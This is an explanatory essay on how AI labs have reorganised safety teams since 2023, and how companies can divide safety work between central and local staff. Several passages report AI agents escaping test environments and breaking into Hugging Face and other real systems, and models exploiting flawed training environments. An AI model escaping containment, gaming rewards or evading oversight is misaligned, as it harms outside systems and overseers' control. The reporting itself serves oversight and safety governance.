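The task must also change slowly enough for people to learn it. Infection control staff deal with many of the same infections every year, and the categories on the government's employment forms stayed consistent enough for Kalev and colleagues to follow workplaces for three decades. The trial of the Prevention Practitioner lasted seven months, which its researchers thought might be too short for a medical practice to change its habits. The 12-team company makes about seven releases in that time. By the last one, the shared AI model may have new abilities,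 and the test that engineers have learned to run may check for the wrong faults.

Derivatives are a closer match for this kind of change. They were new, complicated and profitable, and the people who sold them understood them better than most of those who were supposed to supervise them. The bank studies are therefore more relevant to fast-moving AI work than their mixed results might suggest. Their most relevant warning is about specialists who lack either influence or a clear duty to prevent harm. The trials with family doctors are a better guide for the fixed test of whether a product reveals private data. They support giving each team regular, tailored help and showing it its own results. If one of the 12 teams builds a product that can spend customers' money without asking, the studies of doctors and hospitals offer little precedent.

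## How AI labs have reorganised their safety teams since 2023

The AI labs that build the most advanced models have changed who does their safety work many times since 2023. Journalists usually report that a company has created, moved or closed a team. But a reorganisation can change where people work, what the company expects them to do, or what they have the authority to decide, and these changes have different effects on whether staff adopt safety practices.

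The 12-team company could move Dana to the legal department and let her keep testing every product. It could also leave her where she is but have her test only for leaks of private data, and then nobody would check whether the products give dangerous instructions. If it had given her the power to hold a release, it could take that power back without changing her title, her boss or her tests. A journalist would probably hear that Dana had moved, but the loss of her power over releases could stay secret for years.

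### Teams that companies broke up

In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the remaining members of its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles. The team once had about 30 people, but a reorganisation in late 2022 cut it to about seven. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, and said it was still investing in responsible AI. A former member objected that product staff often couldn't see how the rules applied to them, and that the team's job had been to show them.

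Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, according to The Information, but moved most of the members into the group that built its generative AI products. Meta said these staff would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. It lost a dedicated team but kept people with the relevant skills close to the engineers.

OpenAI has broken up several teams in much the same way as Meta. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying that it was integrating the work more deeply into its research. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had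 sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told reporters that it never received the promised fifth. That share is the nearest thing to a public measure in this case, but even providing it in full would not have shown whether the team's findings changed any release.

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that could do most work as well as people can. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that OpenAI would divide the team among other groups. He wanted more freedom to publish, and he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready. A third team, Mission Alignment, explained the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI created it in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026. The company moved the six or seven members elsewhere and called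 the change routine for a fast-moving company. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist, but Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* lists him among the senior staff who left OpenAI later that year.

None of these OpenAI teams appears to have had the power to stop a release, so closing them removed their mandates rather than any decision-making power. This can still matter because, even if researchers continue their projects in other groups, nobody then has the job of asking whether those projects together solve the problem the team was assigned.

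OpenAI closes other kinds of team too, so closing a safety team is by itself weak evidence that it cares less about safety. Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* describes how the company folded its robotics staff into larger research and product groups in November 2026. It had concluded that its general models could handle robotics without a separate team, and it was under pressure to control its spending. However, weaker safety research may leave faults that nobody finds, whereas everyone will see if the robots work badly.

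### Closer to the engineers, or further away

Other reorganisations have kept a safety team together but moved it under new management. In April 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind, which develops the company's models, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety department, where it was investing more in testing. Pichai expected these changes to make responsibility and accountability clearer.

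The move was a sensible answer to two complaints that specialists often make in interviews, that product teams consult them too late and that they don't know enough about the system. Pichai also wrote that Google was standardising its requirements for launching AI features, but he gave no figures for how many launches met them before or after the move. He presented the changes, which went well beyond safety, as a way to simplify decisions and work faster. The specialists may therefore have gained earlier access to the models but also come under more pressure to approve them.

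OpenAI made a similar change in July 2026. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice-president of research and safety. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), Johannes Heidecke was leaving after two years as head of safety systems, and Saachi Jain became interim head. A shared boss can give safety researchers early access to a model and settle disputes quickly. But because she also answers for research progress, she may settle a dispute in favour of research before anyone above her hears about it. Tests by staff who report to her are not an independent check, because she is also responsible for building the model.

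The merger may have changed less than the new job title suggests, because Stan notes that OpenAI had already put its safety organisation under a research leader once in the previous two years. Outsiders can't tell whether safety staff delay releases less often under Glaese, because they have no record of how often staff did so under Heidecke.

Google then moved some of its safety specialists away from the engineers. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in late August that about 90 people would move from DeepMind in early September to the global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Their work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how chatbots affect people psychologically. The move was part of a wider overhaul in which Google had, earlier in August, changed the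 role of DeepMind's chief and made its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the division's senior vice-president (Deccan Chronicle, *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role*, 2026).

Some of the 90 feared that they would see less of the developers' work on Gemini, Google's main AI model, and would no longer know which questions to ask. They also feared for the independence of their research. Several asked to join teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on its models.

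The fear about access is credible because Google itself had used the same reasoning. If being near the model builders helped the team in 2024, moving away from them in 2026 should make its work harder. How much harder depends, for example, on whether the team still gets new models weeks before launch and can still question the people who trained them.

The move's effect on the team's independence is harder to judge. Inside DeepMind, these staff worked for the division whose models they tested. They now work in global affairs, with colleagues who have to defend Google's products to governments. A finding that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would be awkward in either place. If Google keeps publishing the results of such tests, readers will know that the work continues, but not whether the team got the model early enough for a bad result to lead to changes in it.

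### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its subjects, including biological risk and cybersecurity, to senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report and added that OpenAI called the change streamlining before it sold shares to the public, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The day after Constantin's article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told the publication, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain, its head of safety. The Financial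 Times has not withdrawn its report.

The two accounts largely agree about who does the work but disagree about whether specialists who share a boss still make up a team. Constantin objects that no single team now has the whole picture, which would matter most for dangers that span several fields. For example, if the cybersecurity leader finds a new model fairly good at breaking into computers, and the biology leader finds it fairly good at interpreting laboratory data, each might reasonably judge the risk in their own field to be tolerable. Someone still has to ask whether the model could break into a laboratory's computers and use the data it found there.

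The new arrangement may cover as much as the old one if Jain has the time and the duty to ask that question. If she only collects three separate reports, OpenAI has lost part of the mandate, even though every specialist is still at work. It isn't clear from either account which is the case, or whether anyone's authority over releases has changed.

### The timing of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's summary of OpenAI's technical report, 1,200 agents built their own message board after failing at a task, and 700 joined the attack. The dates rule out OpenAI's closure of its catastrophic-risk team as a cause.

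| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July | Wired reports that OpenAI's safety teams will answer to Mia Glaese |
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |
| End of July | OpenAI disbands Preparedness, according to the Financial Times |
| 18 August | OpenAI denies that it has disbanded the team |

A change at the end of July cannot have caused an attack that was over by the 13th. A team can weaken before it closes, as its members lose heart or look for other jobs, but showing that this happened would require evidence from the preceding months. The attack could instead have influenced the change, since OpenAI knew about the attack by the time it reportedly made the change.

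If the Financial Times is right about the date, OpenAI still had a dedicated Preparedness team when its agents escaped, so the attack is not evidence against the later arrangement. It is also only weak evidence against dedicated teams. Containing dangerous models was part of this team's job, but it may not have approved the test environment or been able to stop the test.

The merger of safety and research is harder to rule out as a cause, because Chen had already sent his memo and Wired had reported the merger the day before the attack began. It is still an unlikely cause, because engineers usually take weeks or months to isolate a test environment and set up monitoring of the agents inside it. A new reporting line would hardly have weakened those defences within days. It could more easily affect how well OpenAI protects its tests a year later.

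OpenAI had also closed Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment between five months and two years before the attack. Superalignment's research was the closest in subject, and OpenAI might have understood its agents better if that team had survived, but there is no way to test this. OpenAI also reorganises so often that many incidents will fall close to a reorganisation by chance. Between May 2024 and August 2026 it closed those three teams, merged safety with research and reportedly split up Preparedness. An incident on a random day in that period would have had more than a one in three chance of falling within six weeks of one of these changes.

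### Engineers who moved into safety work

Anthropic had similar incidents while it was moving staff into security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a push that the company's security team began in early April 2026 and that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

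Anthropic had decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to be a target for well-funded attackers, and staff were using so many autonomous agents that the old access controls were no longer suitable. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gives a more general reason for involving other staff, which is that many of its safety goals require different departments to work together.

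The reassignment was not a response to the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, although Anthropic described it in a post about them. Fortune (2026) also reports that it began in April. It was temporary, and each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work. Most had done so by early summer. Tying people's return to a result is better than setting a date, because a date can pass before the problem is fixed. But Anthropic's post does not list the criteria, so outsiders can't judge how strict they were.

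Anthropic did publish some evidence of adoption from the same period. It trains models in "environments", sets of tasks that reward the model for success, but in some of them the model can earn the reward without doing the task. By spring 2026, staff were producing environments faster than the company could check them. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. Specialist teams rebuilt the checking process while the people who had made the environments tested and repaired them. The company flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments and let each flagged one back into training only after a repair.

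This is better evidence than a headcount, because the findings changed what went into training. But it doesn't allow a before-and-after comparison, since Anthropic gives no equivalent percentage for the months before April. Anthropic had already acted on such findings in February, when it discarded three days of training after noticing that a model had started to write notes to an imaginary reviewer. Anthropic also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

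Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments to find out how they could affect its behaviour. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before that training, and several of the company's public models, did not misbehave as much. The experiment supports the practice of checking environments, but it can't show how much harm the April freeze prevented, because the model was trained on an unusually high concentration of flawed tasks and another AI model simulated the results of its actions.

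Anthropic says the April push also overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies. In the incidents it disclosed in July, its models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests because an outside company's test environment had an internet connection that it should not have had. In a letter to Anthropic, US Representative Casar's office objected that the company had failed to notice the earliest incident, which happened in April, for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic added that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

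Anthropic's 150 extra engineers did not protect it from a danger outside their mandate. The move may well have prevented attacks on Anthropic's own systems, so the incidents don't show that it was a mistake. They do weaken the idea that these failures come mainly from closing safety teams, because Anthropic had such failures while it was adding people to security. The two companies' failures differed, however, because OpenAI's models found an unknown weakness and used it to escape from a sealed environment, whereas Anthropic's models had an open connection.

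On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another reassignment of staff. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

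The delay is more informative than the number of staff, because the company had to give something up for it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Investors were likely to dislike both decisions. The company also reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 internal security issues, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious and how many remain. Amodei argued that voluntary commitments by individual companies are not enough and that the law should require safeguards.

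### What outsiders can observe

Outsiders usually find out when people move, because staff talk to journalists and departures are hard to hide. Mint reported that David Robinson, who worked on OpenAI's system cards (documents describing a model and its safety tests), had left the company. A month earlier he had written that the company was changing a great deal, but that he was unsure whether it was changing fast enough. Outsiders can tell from such a departure that a company has lost experience, but not whether someone else has taken over the work.

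Headcounts can mislead in both directions. The 90 people at Google might run the same tests as before but get the models later than they used to. Most of the 150 engineers at Anthropic had probably returned to product work by the time the public heard about them.

A change in a safety team's mandate can be visible in what a company publishes. If a lab has reported tests for biological risk with every major model and then stops, something has changed, even if the organisation chart looks the same. Decision authority is much harder to observe, because few outsiders see the decisions, even when a published framework specifies who makes the final one. If safety staff raise no objections for a year, they may have found nothing serious or learned that objecting is pointless.

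People inside OpenAI could explain its safety reorganisations if they felt free to talk. In early October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI had told him only that he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR, but that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) also reports that Balesni denied leaking the company's intellectual property, which he understood to be the accusation.

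OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that raising safety concerns had played any part in the firings, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The public evidence does not show who is right. Other employees can't see the evidence either, so some may decide that talking to outside evaluators is too risky, even if OpenAI acted fairly.

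In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". The terms for the outside assessors OpenAI announced in November are narrower, according to researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

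Access to messages would greatly help an assessor judge who has decision authority. In the 12-team company, an assessor could learn from Dana's test results that she found the coding assistant deleting files, but only from her exchange with the product director that she objected and he released the product anyway.

According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether the company's models could secretly work against its intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. Their work may show whether staff carry out important safety practices and whether those practices are effective, but it will not establish who can stop a release.

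OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not do so solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

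## Dividing the work between a central team and other staff

Much of the dispute over OpenAI's reorganisations arose because a team's name does not show who does which task. A manager dividing safety work can avoid this confusion by listing the tasks before choosing who will do them. Nobody has tested the steps below as a whole, but each one addresses a failure that staff at AI companies have described.

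### From a list of tasks to a list of names

The manager first lists every task that the practice creates. For the 12-team company's safety evaluation, somebody has to write the tests, update them when the shared AI model changes, run them on each release, interpret unclear results and repair faults. Somebody also has to decide whether a product may go out with a known fault, compare results across the 12 products, and check that the records are accurate. A company that lists only "run the tests" will probably overlook the other tasks until one of them goes wrong.

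The manager then asks how much skill each task needs, how bad it would be if someone missed it once, how often it recurs, and whether the person doing it loses anything by reporting a bad result. A task is better suited to the central team if it needs scarce skills or if missing it could cause severe harm. Rare tasks also suit the central team, because an engineer who does one once a year has to relearn it each time. A few specialists cannot keep up with frequent tasks, so the building teams are better placed to do those. If there is a conflict of interest, the task should go to someone whose boss and bonus do not depend on the release.

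These answers often conflict, and splitting the task can help. The coding assistant needs testing often and the tests are fairly easy, which favours having an engineer in the team run them, but that engineer's boss wants the assistant released. The engineer could run the tests while the software sends the raw results straight to the central team, so that nobody can edit them first.

Each task then needs someone to do it, someone accountable for it and someone with the authority to make decisions. The table shows one way to assign these roles, with a local safety lead in each building team.

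| Task | Main reason for the choice | Who does it | Who answers for it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write and update the tests | Scarce skill | Central team | Head of the central team | Head of the central team |
| Test a routine release | Frequent, and needs knowledge of the product | Local safety lead | Product director | Local safety lead, who can hold the release |
| Review a high-risk release | Severe harm if someone misses a fault | Central team | Head of the central team | Head of the central team, who can hold the release |
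| Repair a fault | Needs knowledge of the product | Building team | Product director | Central team, which confirms that the repair works |
| Release despite a serious fault | Strong conflict of interest | Product director, who makes the case in writing | Chief executive | Chief executive |
| Compare results across products | No building team sees them all | Central team | Head of the central team | Head of the central team |
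| Check the records | Both kinds of team have an interest in the result | An auditor from outside both | Auditor | Board committee |

The accountable person should control the time or money that the worker needs. The product director answers for routine tests because the director sets the engineers' schedules. With this arrangement, Dana could have held the release of the coding assistant when she found that it deleted files. The product director could have asked the chief executive to overrule her, but the chief executive would have had to sign the decision. The company should also decide in advance what happens if the chief executive doesn't reply in time. If the release goes ahead automatically, a chief executive who is too busy to reply has in effect approved it.

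Next, the company has to free up the time, usually by taking it from other work. An engineer does not have half a day for tests if the team's plan already fills every day with new features, so the director must drop a feature or hire someone. Mathur reports that when Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects in 2026, they came mainly from the teams that train its models and run them for users. The company gave up some of its capacity to build models.

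Finally, the manager sets a date to review the arrangement, perhaps in six months, and names someone to lead the review. It helps to have written down why the company gave each task to the central team or to other staff. For example, if the company left a product's tests to a local lead because the product could only answer questions, that reason no longer applies once the product can spend customers' money, and the review should happen early.

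### Builders, reviewers and auditors

Many companies already divide responsibility in a similar way, using what risk managers call the three lines model. In PwC's definition, the first line builds and operates systems, the second reviews and governs, and the third assures and audits. In the 12-team company, the engineers and local leads would be the first line, Dana's central team the second, and an auditor who reports to the board the third. Under this model, the builders can lead the work while other people check it, and 56 per cent of the executives in PwC's survey said that builders led the work.

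The checks are less independent than they look if everyone uses the same tools. Suppose each line misses one serious fault in five. If the misses are unrelated, only one fault in 125 gets past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). But if the company's tests cannot detect one fault in ten, and all three lines rely on those tests, at least one in ten will get through. An auditor who confirms that the engineers ran the tests has not shown that the tests work. People may also take less care when they know that someone else will check, a danger the bank studies raise about specialists.

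Reviewers also tend to become advisers, and the two jobs conflict. If Dana advises a team on its design in March and reviews the product in May, reporting a fault in that design means criticising her own advice. Another member of the central team could do the review, unless the company has only one specialist. A firm of 15 people can't staff three lines of defence, but it could have colleagues test each other's products and pay an outsider to check the records once a year.

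Another weakness is that an auditor who comes once a year may not examine a release until almost a year after customers received it. The three lines model also doesn't specify who can stop a release.

### What outside rules fix

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a detailed version of the same division. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company can use it to comply with obligations under the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter is for providers of the most advanced models. The chairs who drafted it assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

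Signatories must define who owns the risks from their models, who supports and monitors the work of managing those risks, who provides assurance that this work is adequate, and who oversees all of it. The chapter describes one arrangement that the EU will presume to be sufficient. Executives who run research or product development own the risks that their departments create. At least one executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work on those risks. A head of audit or someone in a similar role provides assurance, and a board committee provides oversight. Smaller companies can assign oversight to a single board member.

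Under this division, a company could not make someone like Mia Glaese its only monitoring executive, because her post at OpenAI covers research as well as safety. She could own the risks while someone else did the monitoring. Her appointment does not show that OpenAI breached the commitment, because OpenAI might have someone else in the monitoring role, and a company may also meet the commitment in another way.

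Signatories' boards and executives must also oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people in these roles. Including computing power matters because OpenAI's Superalignment team sometimes struggled to get it, according to one of the team's leaders. However, the chapter's section on responsibilities doesn't give the monitoring executive the power to stop a release. Another part requires signatories to base their decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether the risks are acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary in *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Each company still has to choose who makes that judgement.

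California's SB 53 is a binding law that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its most extensive requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to describe the internal governance that will ensure they follow it. The law does not require a safety officer, a safety team or a board committee.

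A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The law is therefore easier to enforce against a company that makes precise promises. If a framework promises that a central team will review every high-risk model, skipping a review could be a violation. A promise to "consider safety throughout development" is almost impossible to break. A company can weaken its promises later, but it must publish any material change and explain the reasons for it within 30 days.

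The division of work also affects who gets SB 53's special whistleblower protections, which cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A full-time specialist in those risks clearly qualifies, and an engineer with a formally assigned safety duty probably does too. A volunteer might not, although California's general whistleblower law still applies to other staff. This is a good reason to put shared responsibility in writing. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers, update them monthly on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

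The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, names more roles than SB 53 but is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which the companies agreed to four layers: internal controls on their models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes problems, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both the team and the auditor. If the internal team repairs a control and then judges whether the repair worked, the auditor is the only independent check on the repair.

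The signatories can choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides no common auditor or single testing method, so favourable reports on two companies may mean quite different things. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could help, but Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. A signatory that later dropped its auditor would mainly risk bad publicity.

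Most companies that build products on someone else's model are not covered by SB 53 or the EU's safety chapter. They can still adopt practices from both, and a template from METR (2025) combines their requirements in one framework that includes a section on decision-making.

### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company's leaders reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's equivalent document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, gave the final decision to the chief executive together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose job was to make the policy work.

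At Anthropic, an officer with a safety duty shared the decision with the chief executive. How much this helps depends on whether the officer can hold out against the chief executive, who is also the officer's boss. Anthropic's and OpenAI's designs may both be out of date, since Anthropic has replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3 and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026.

The rules that bind decision-makers matter as much as who the decision-makers are. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin objected that version 3 abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded with a list of the company's costly decisions, including a delay to its Mythos model. Both can be right, because a company may choose caution in a particular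 case without having promised it. But staff who want a delay are in a stronger position when they can point to a promise.

Calvin also complained that Anthropic had added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. If he is right, this is a serious gap. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 all happened during tests, so blocking a release to customers would have been too late to prevent them. The 12-team company should decide who can stop a test and make sure that person is available whenever a test is running.

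Anthropic has an unusual body above its executives, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board's directors but has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. The trust could act against leaders who ignored safety for months, but it is much too slow to settle a dispute about an imminent launch. According to Mathur, Amodei has also called for a law that would let regulators block releases and internal training runs when the risks are unacceptable. Such a law would place some decision authority outside the company.

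### How much to centralise

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* reports a survey of 12 experts on whether companies should centralise the management of responsible AI in a specific function. Half agreed or strongly agreed, but the article describes 11 of the 12 as favouring a mixture of central and local management. That figure may be too high, because the chart behind it includes everyone who mentioned centralised management in a written answer, including any who mentioned it to criticise it.

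David Hardoon of Aboitiz Data Innovation argued that a central team allows common standards, economies of scale and lower coordination costs. Linda Leopold, head of responsible AI at H&M Group, thought somebody has to be in charge of the strategy and provide expertise. Paula Goldman of Salesforce did not take a side. She said engineering, security, product and legal staff necessarily handle different parts of the work, but someone must see how the parts fit together. Her argument supports having one person in the 12-team company compare results from products that share a model.

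Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership strongly disagreed with centralising. She argued that sending every project through the same controls becomes a disadvantage when a project is complex, and that responsible development should involve everyone who builds the system. This is a good argument against a central team that does all the work, but a weaker one against a central team that writes minimum standards and lets the team building each system add to them. Even Hardoon, who strongly agreed with centralising, wanted each department to carry out the work itself.

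According to the article, a central team without clear decision rights will have "the responsibility but none of the authority" it needs. The article also says that a team that answers for every use of AI in the company, including a salesperson's chatbot, becomes a bottleneck, but one that covers only official AI projects will miss risks elsewhere. These are the opinions of a panel of 12 people, several of whom led responsible AI work at large companies and so had reason to value a central team. The panel did not compare results under different arrangements.

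In their case study of more than 50 business units, Jafari Meimandi and colleagues found that a central group had principles but little means of enforcing them, so its influence depended heavily on personal relationships and local enthusiasts. Technical teams had central tools for testing fairness and explaining a model's results, but often couldn't tell which measures mattered for their own product. Consent and disclosure practices also varied between countries, and only some of the differences had good legal reasons.

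Work was more consistent where the company had explicitly assigned responsibility for documentation, review or monitoring. Staff were also more likely to use a tool if it was built into software they already used. For the 12-team company, this suggests putting the safety tests into the program engineers use to publish releases, instead of sending them a separate document.

The researchers recommend a few minimum practices for every unit, whatever its risk, a checklist for spotting high-risk uses, and a way for units to report central tools that do not work for them. They also advise companies to "prioritize visibility over control", so that the central team knows where AI is used and how people evaluate it, without prescribing every step. That advice suits the systems they examined, such as product recommendations, sales forecasts and audience targeting, where one bad result usually does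 limited harm. The same advice would be unwise for an AI agent that could break into other companies' computers, because knowing about that danger does not prevent it.

Developers at group level helped to build more than half of the AI systems in those units, so the centre was building as well as advising. A central group that has helped to build a system has the same conflict of interest as any other builder, and somebody else should review the result.

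### The arithmetic for 12 teams

The 12-team company is now busier, with each team releasing a new version every week, or 48 releases a month in total. Dana leads a central team of four, and each member has 18 working days a month for reviews and related work. A full review takes three days because it includes attempts to break the product as well as the fixed tests.

Together the reviewers have 72 days a month, enough for 24 reviews. If every release needs a review, the backlog grows by 24 a month. After three months, 72 releases are waiting, so a version that joins the queue then will wait another three months and be obsolete long before anyone reviews it. In practice, directors would ask for waivers (permission to release without a review), and about half the releases would go out unchecked. Keeping up with every release would take eight reviewers.

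Suppose the central team instead reviews only the riskiest quarter of releases. Those 12 reviews would take 36 days a month, leaving Dana's team another 36. The team could spend 12 of those days training the local safety leads, one day for each lead. It could spend nine more auditing a quarter of the routine releases, at a day each. That would leave 15 days for updating the tests and dealing with unclear results. The local leads would test the other 36 releases at half a day each, or 18 days a month. In total, this would take 90 days a month, the work of five people instead of eight.

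These figures depend on assumptions that a company should check against its own records.

| What changes | Days available | Days for high-risk reviews | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 | 36 | 36 |
| A review takes four days | 72 | 48 | 24 |
| One of the four reviewers leaves | 54 | 36 | 18 |
| One leaves and a review takes four days | 54 | 48 | 6 |
| Half of the releases are high-risk | 72 | 72 | 0 |
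| Releases double to 96 a month | 72 | 72 | 0 |

The arrangement still works after any one of the smaller changes, but works poorly after two at once. When no days are left, the team will probably cut training and audits first, because nobody is waiting for them, and the local leads' work may then get worse without anyone noticing. The spare days are also a reserve for busy months. If 20 risky releases arrive instead of 12, the reviews take 60 days and leave only 12 days for other work. The team can keep up for that month if it postpones all training and audits and a little of its work on the tests.

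A new version of the shared model would affect all 12 products at once. If each product needed a full review, the reviews would take 36 person-days in a single week, and the team has about 18. The central team would do better to test the model once, before any product uses it, and leave the local leads to test what is specific to each product.

The result also depends on how well the company identifies risky releases. Suppose eight of the 48 releases contain a serious fault, central reviewers catch 80 per cent of the faults in the releases they review, and local leads catch 50 per cent. If the central team reviews half of the releases in order of arrival and the rest go out on waivers, it will see about four of the faults and catch 3.2. If the company uses the mixed arrangement and the quarter of releases it rates riskiest contains five of the eight faults, the central team catches four and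 the local leads catch 1.5, for a total of 5.5.

If the company picks out risky releases no better than chance, the mixed arrangement still catches 4.6 faults. It falls slightly behind, at 3.1, only if the local leads also catch no more than a quarter of the faults. A company that can neither identify its risky products nor train its engineers should hire more reviewers or release less often.

Product directors should not decide which releases count as risky, because they can launch faster if they label a release "routine". It is safer to use fixed criteria, such as sending a release to the central team whenever the product gains the ability to spend money or delete files, handles medical information, or has had a serious fault in the past three months. An auditor can then check the releases labelled routine against those criteria.

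### Signs of failure

Each arrangement tends to fail in its own way, and a company can often see the signs in ordinary records before a serious incident.

| Arrangement | Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated team | The backlog grows for two months in a row | The team reviews too much, or has too few people | Give routine releases to local leads, hire, or slow the releases |
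| Dedicated team | Reviewers hear about launches only days beforehand | Teams see the review as a delay, and nobody has to give notice | Require a review booking before anyone can set a launch date |
| Shared responsibility | Engineers close findings without changing the product | Their managers lose time by repairing faults | Have someone from another team confirm each closure |
| Shared responsibility | Teams skip tests in busy months | The time for testing exists only on paper | Remove other work from the plan, and block releases without a test result |
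| Hybrid | Waivers rise | Deadlines are too tight, or the tests raise false alarms | Give each waiver a senior signature, a reason and an end date |
| Hybrid | Local leads send the central team almost nothing, or almost everything | The criteria for risky releases are unclear | Rewrite the criteria using recent disputed cases |

A rise in waivers can have a harmless cause, so the manager should look at individual cases before changing the arrangement. If waivers rise from three a month to nine and seven of the nine concern a test that keeps raising false alarms, the test needs repair. If most of them come from one director in the week before a launch, the chief executive should stop signing them.

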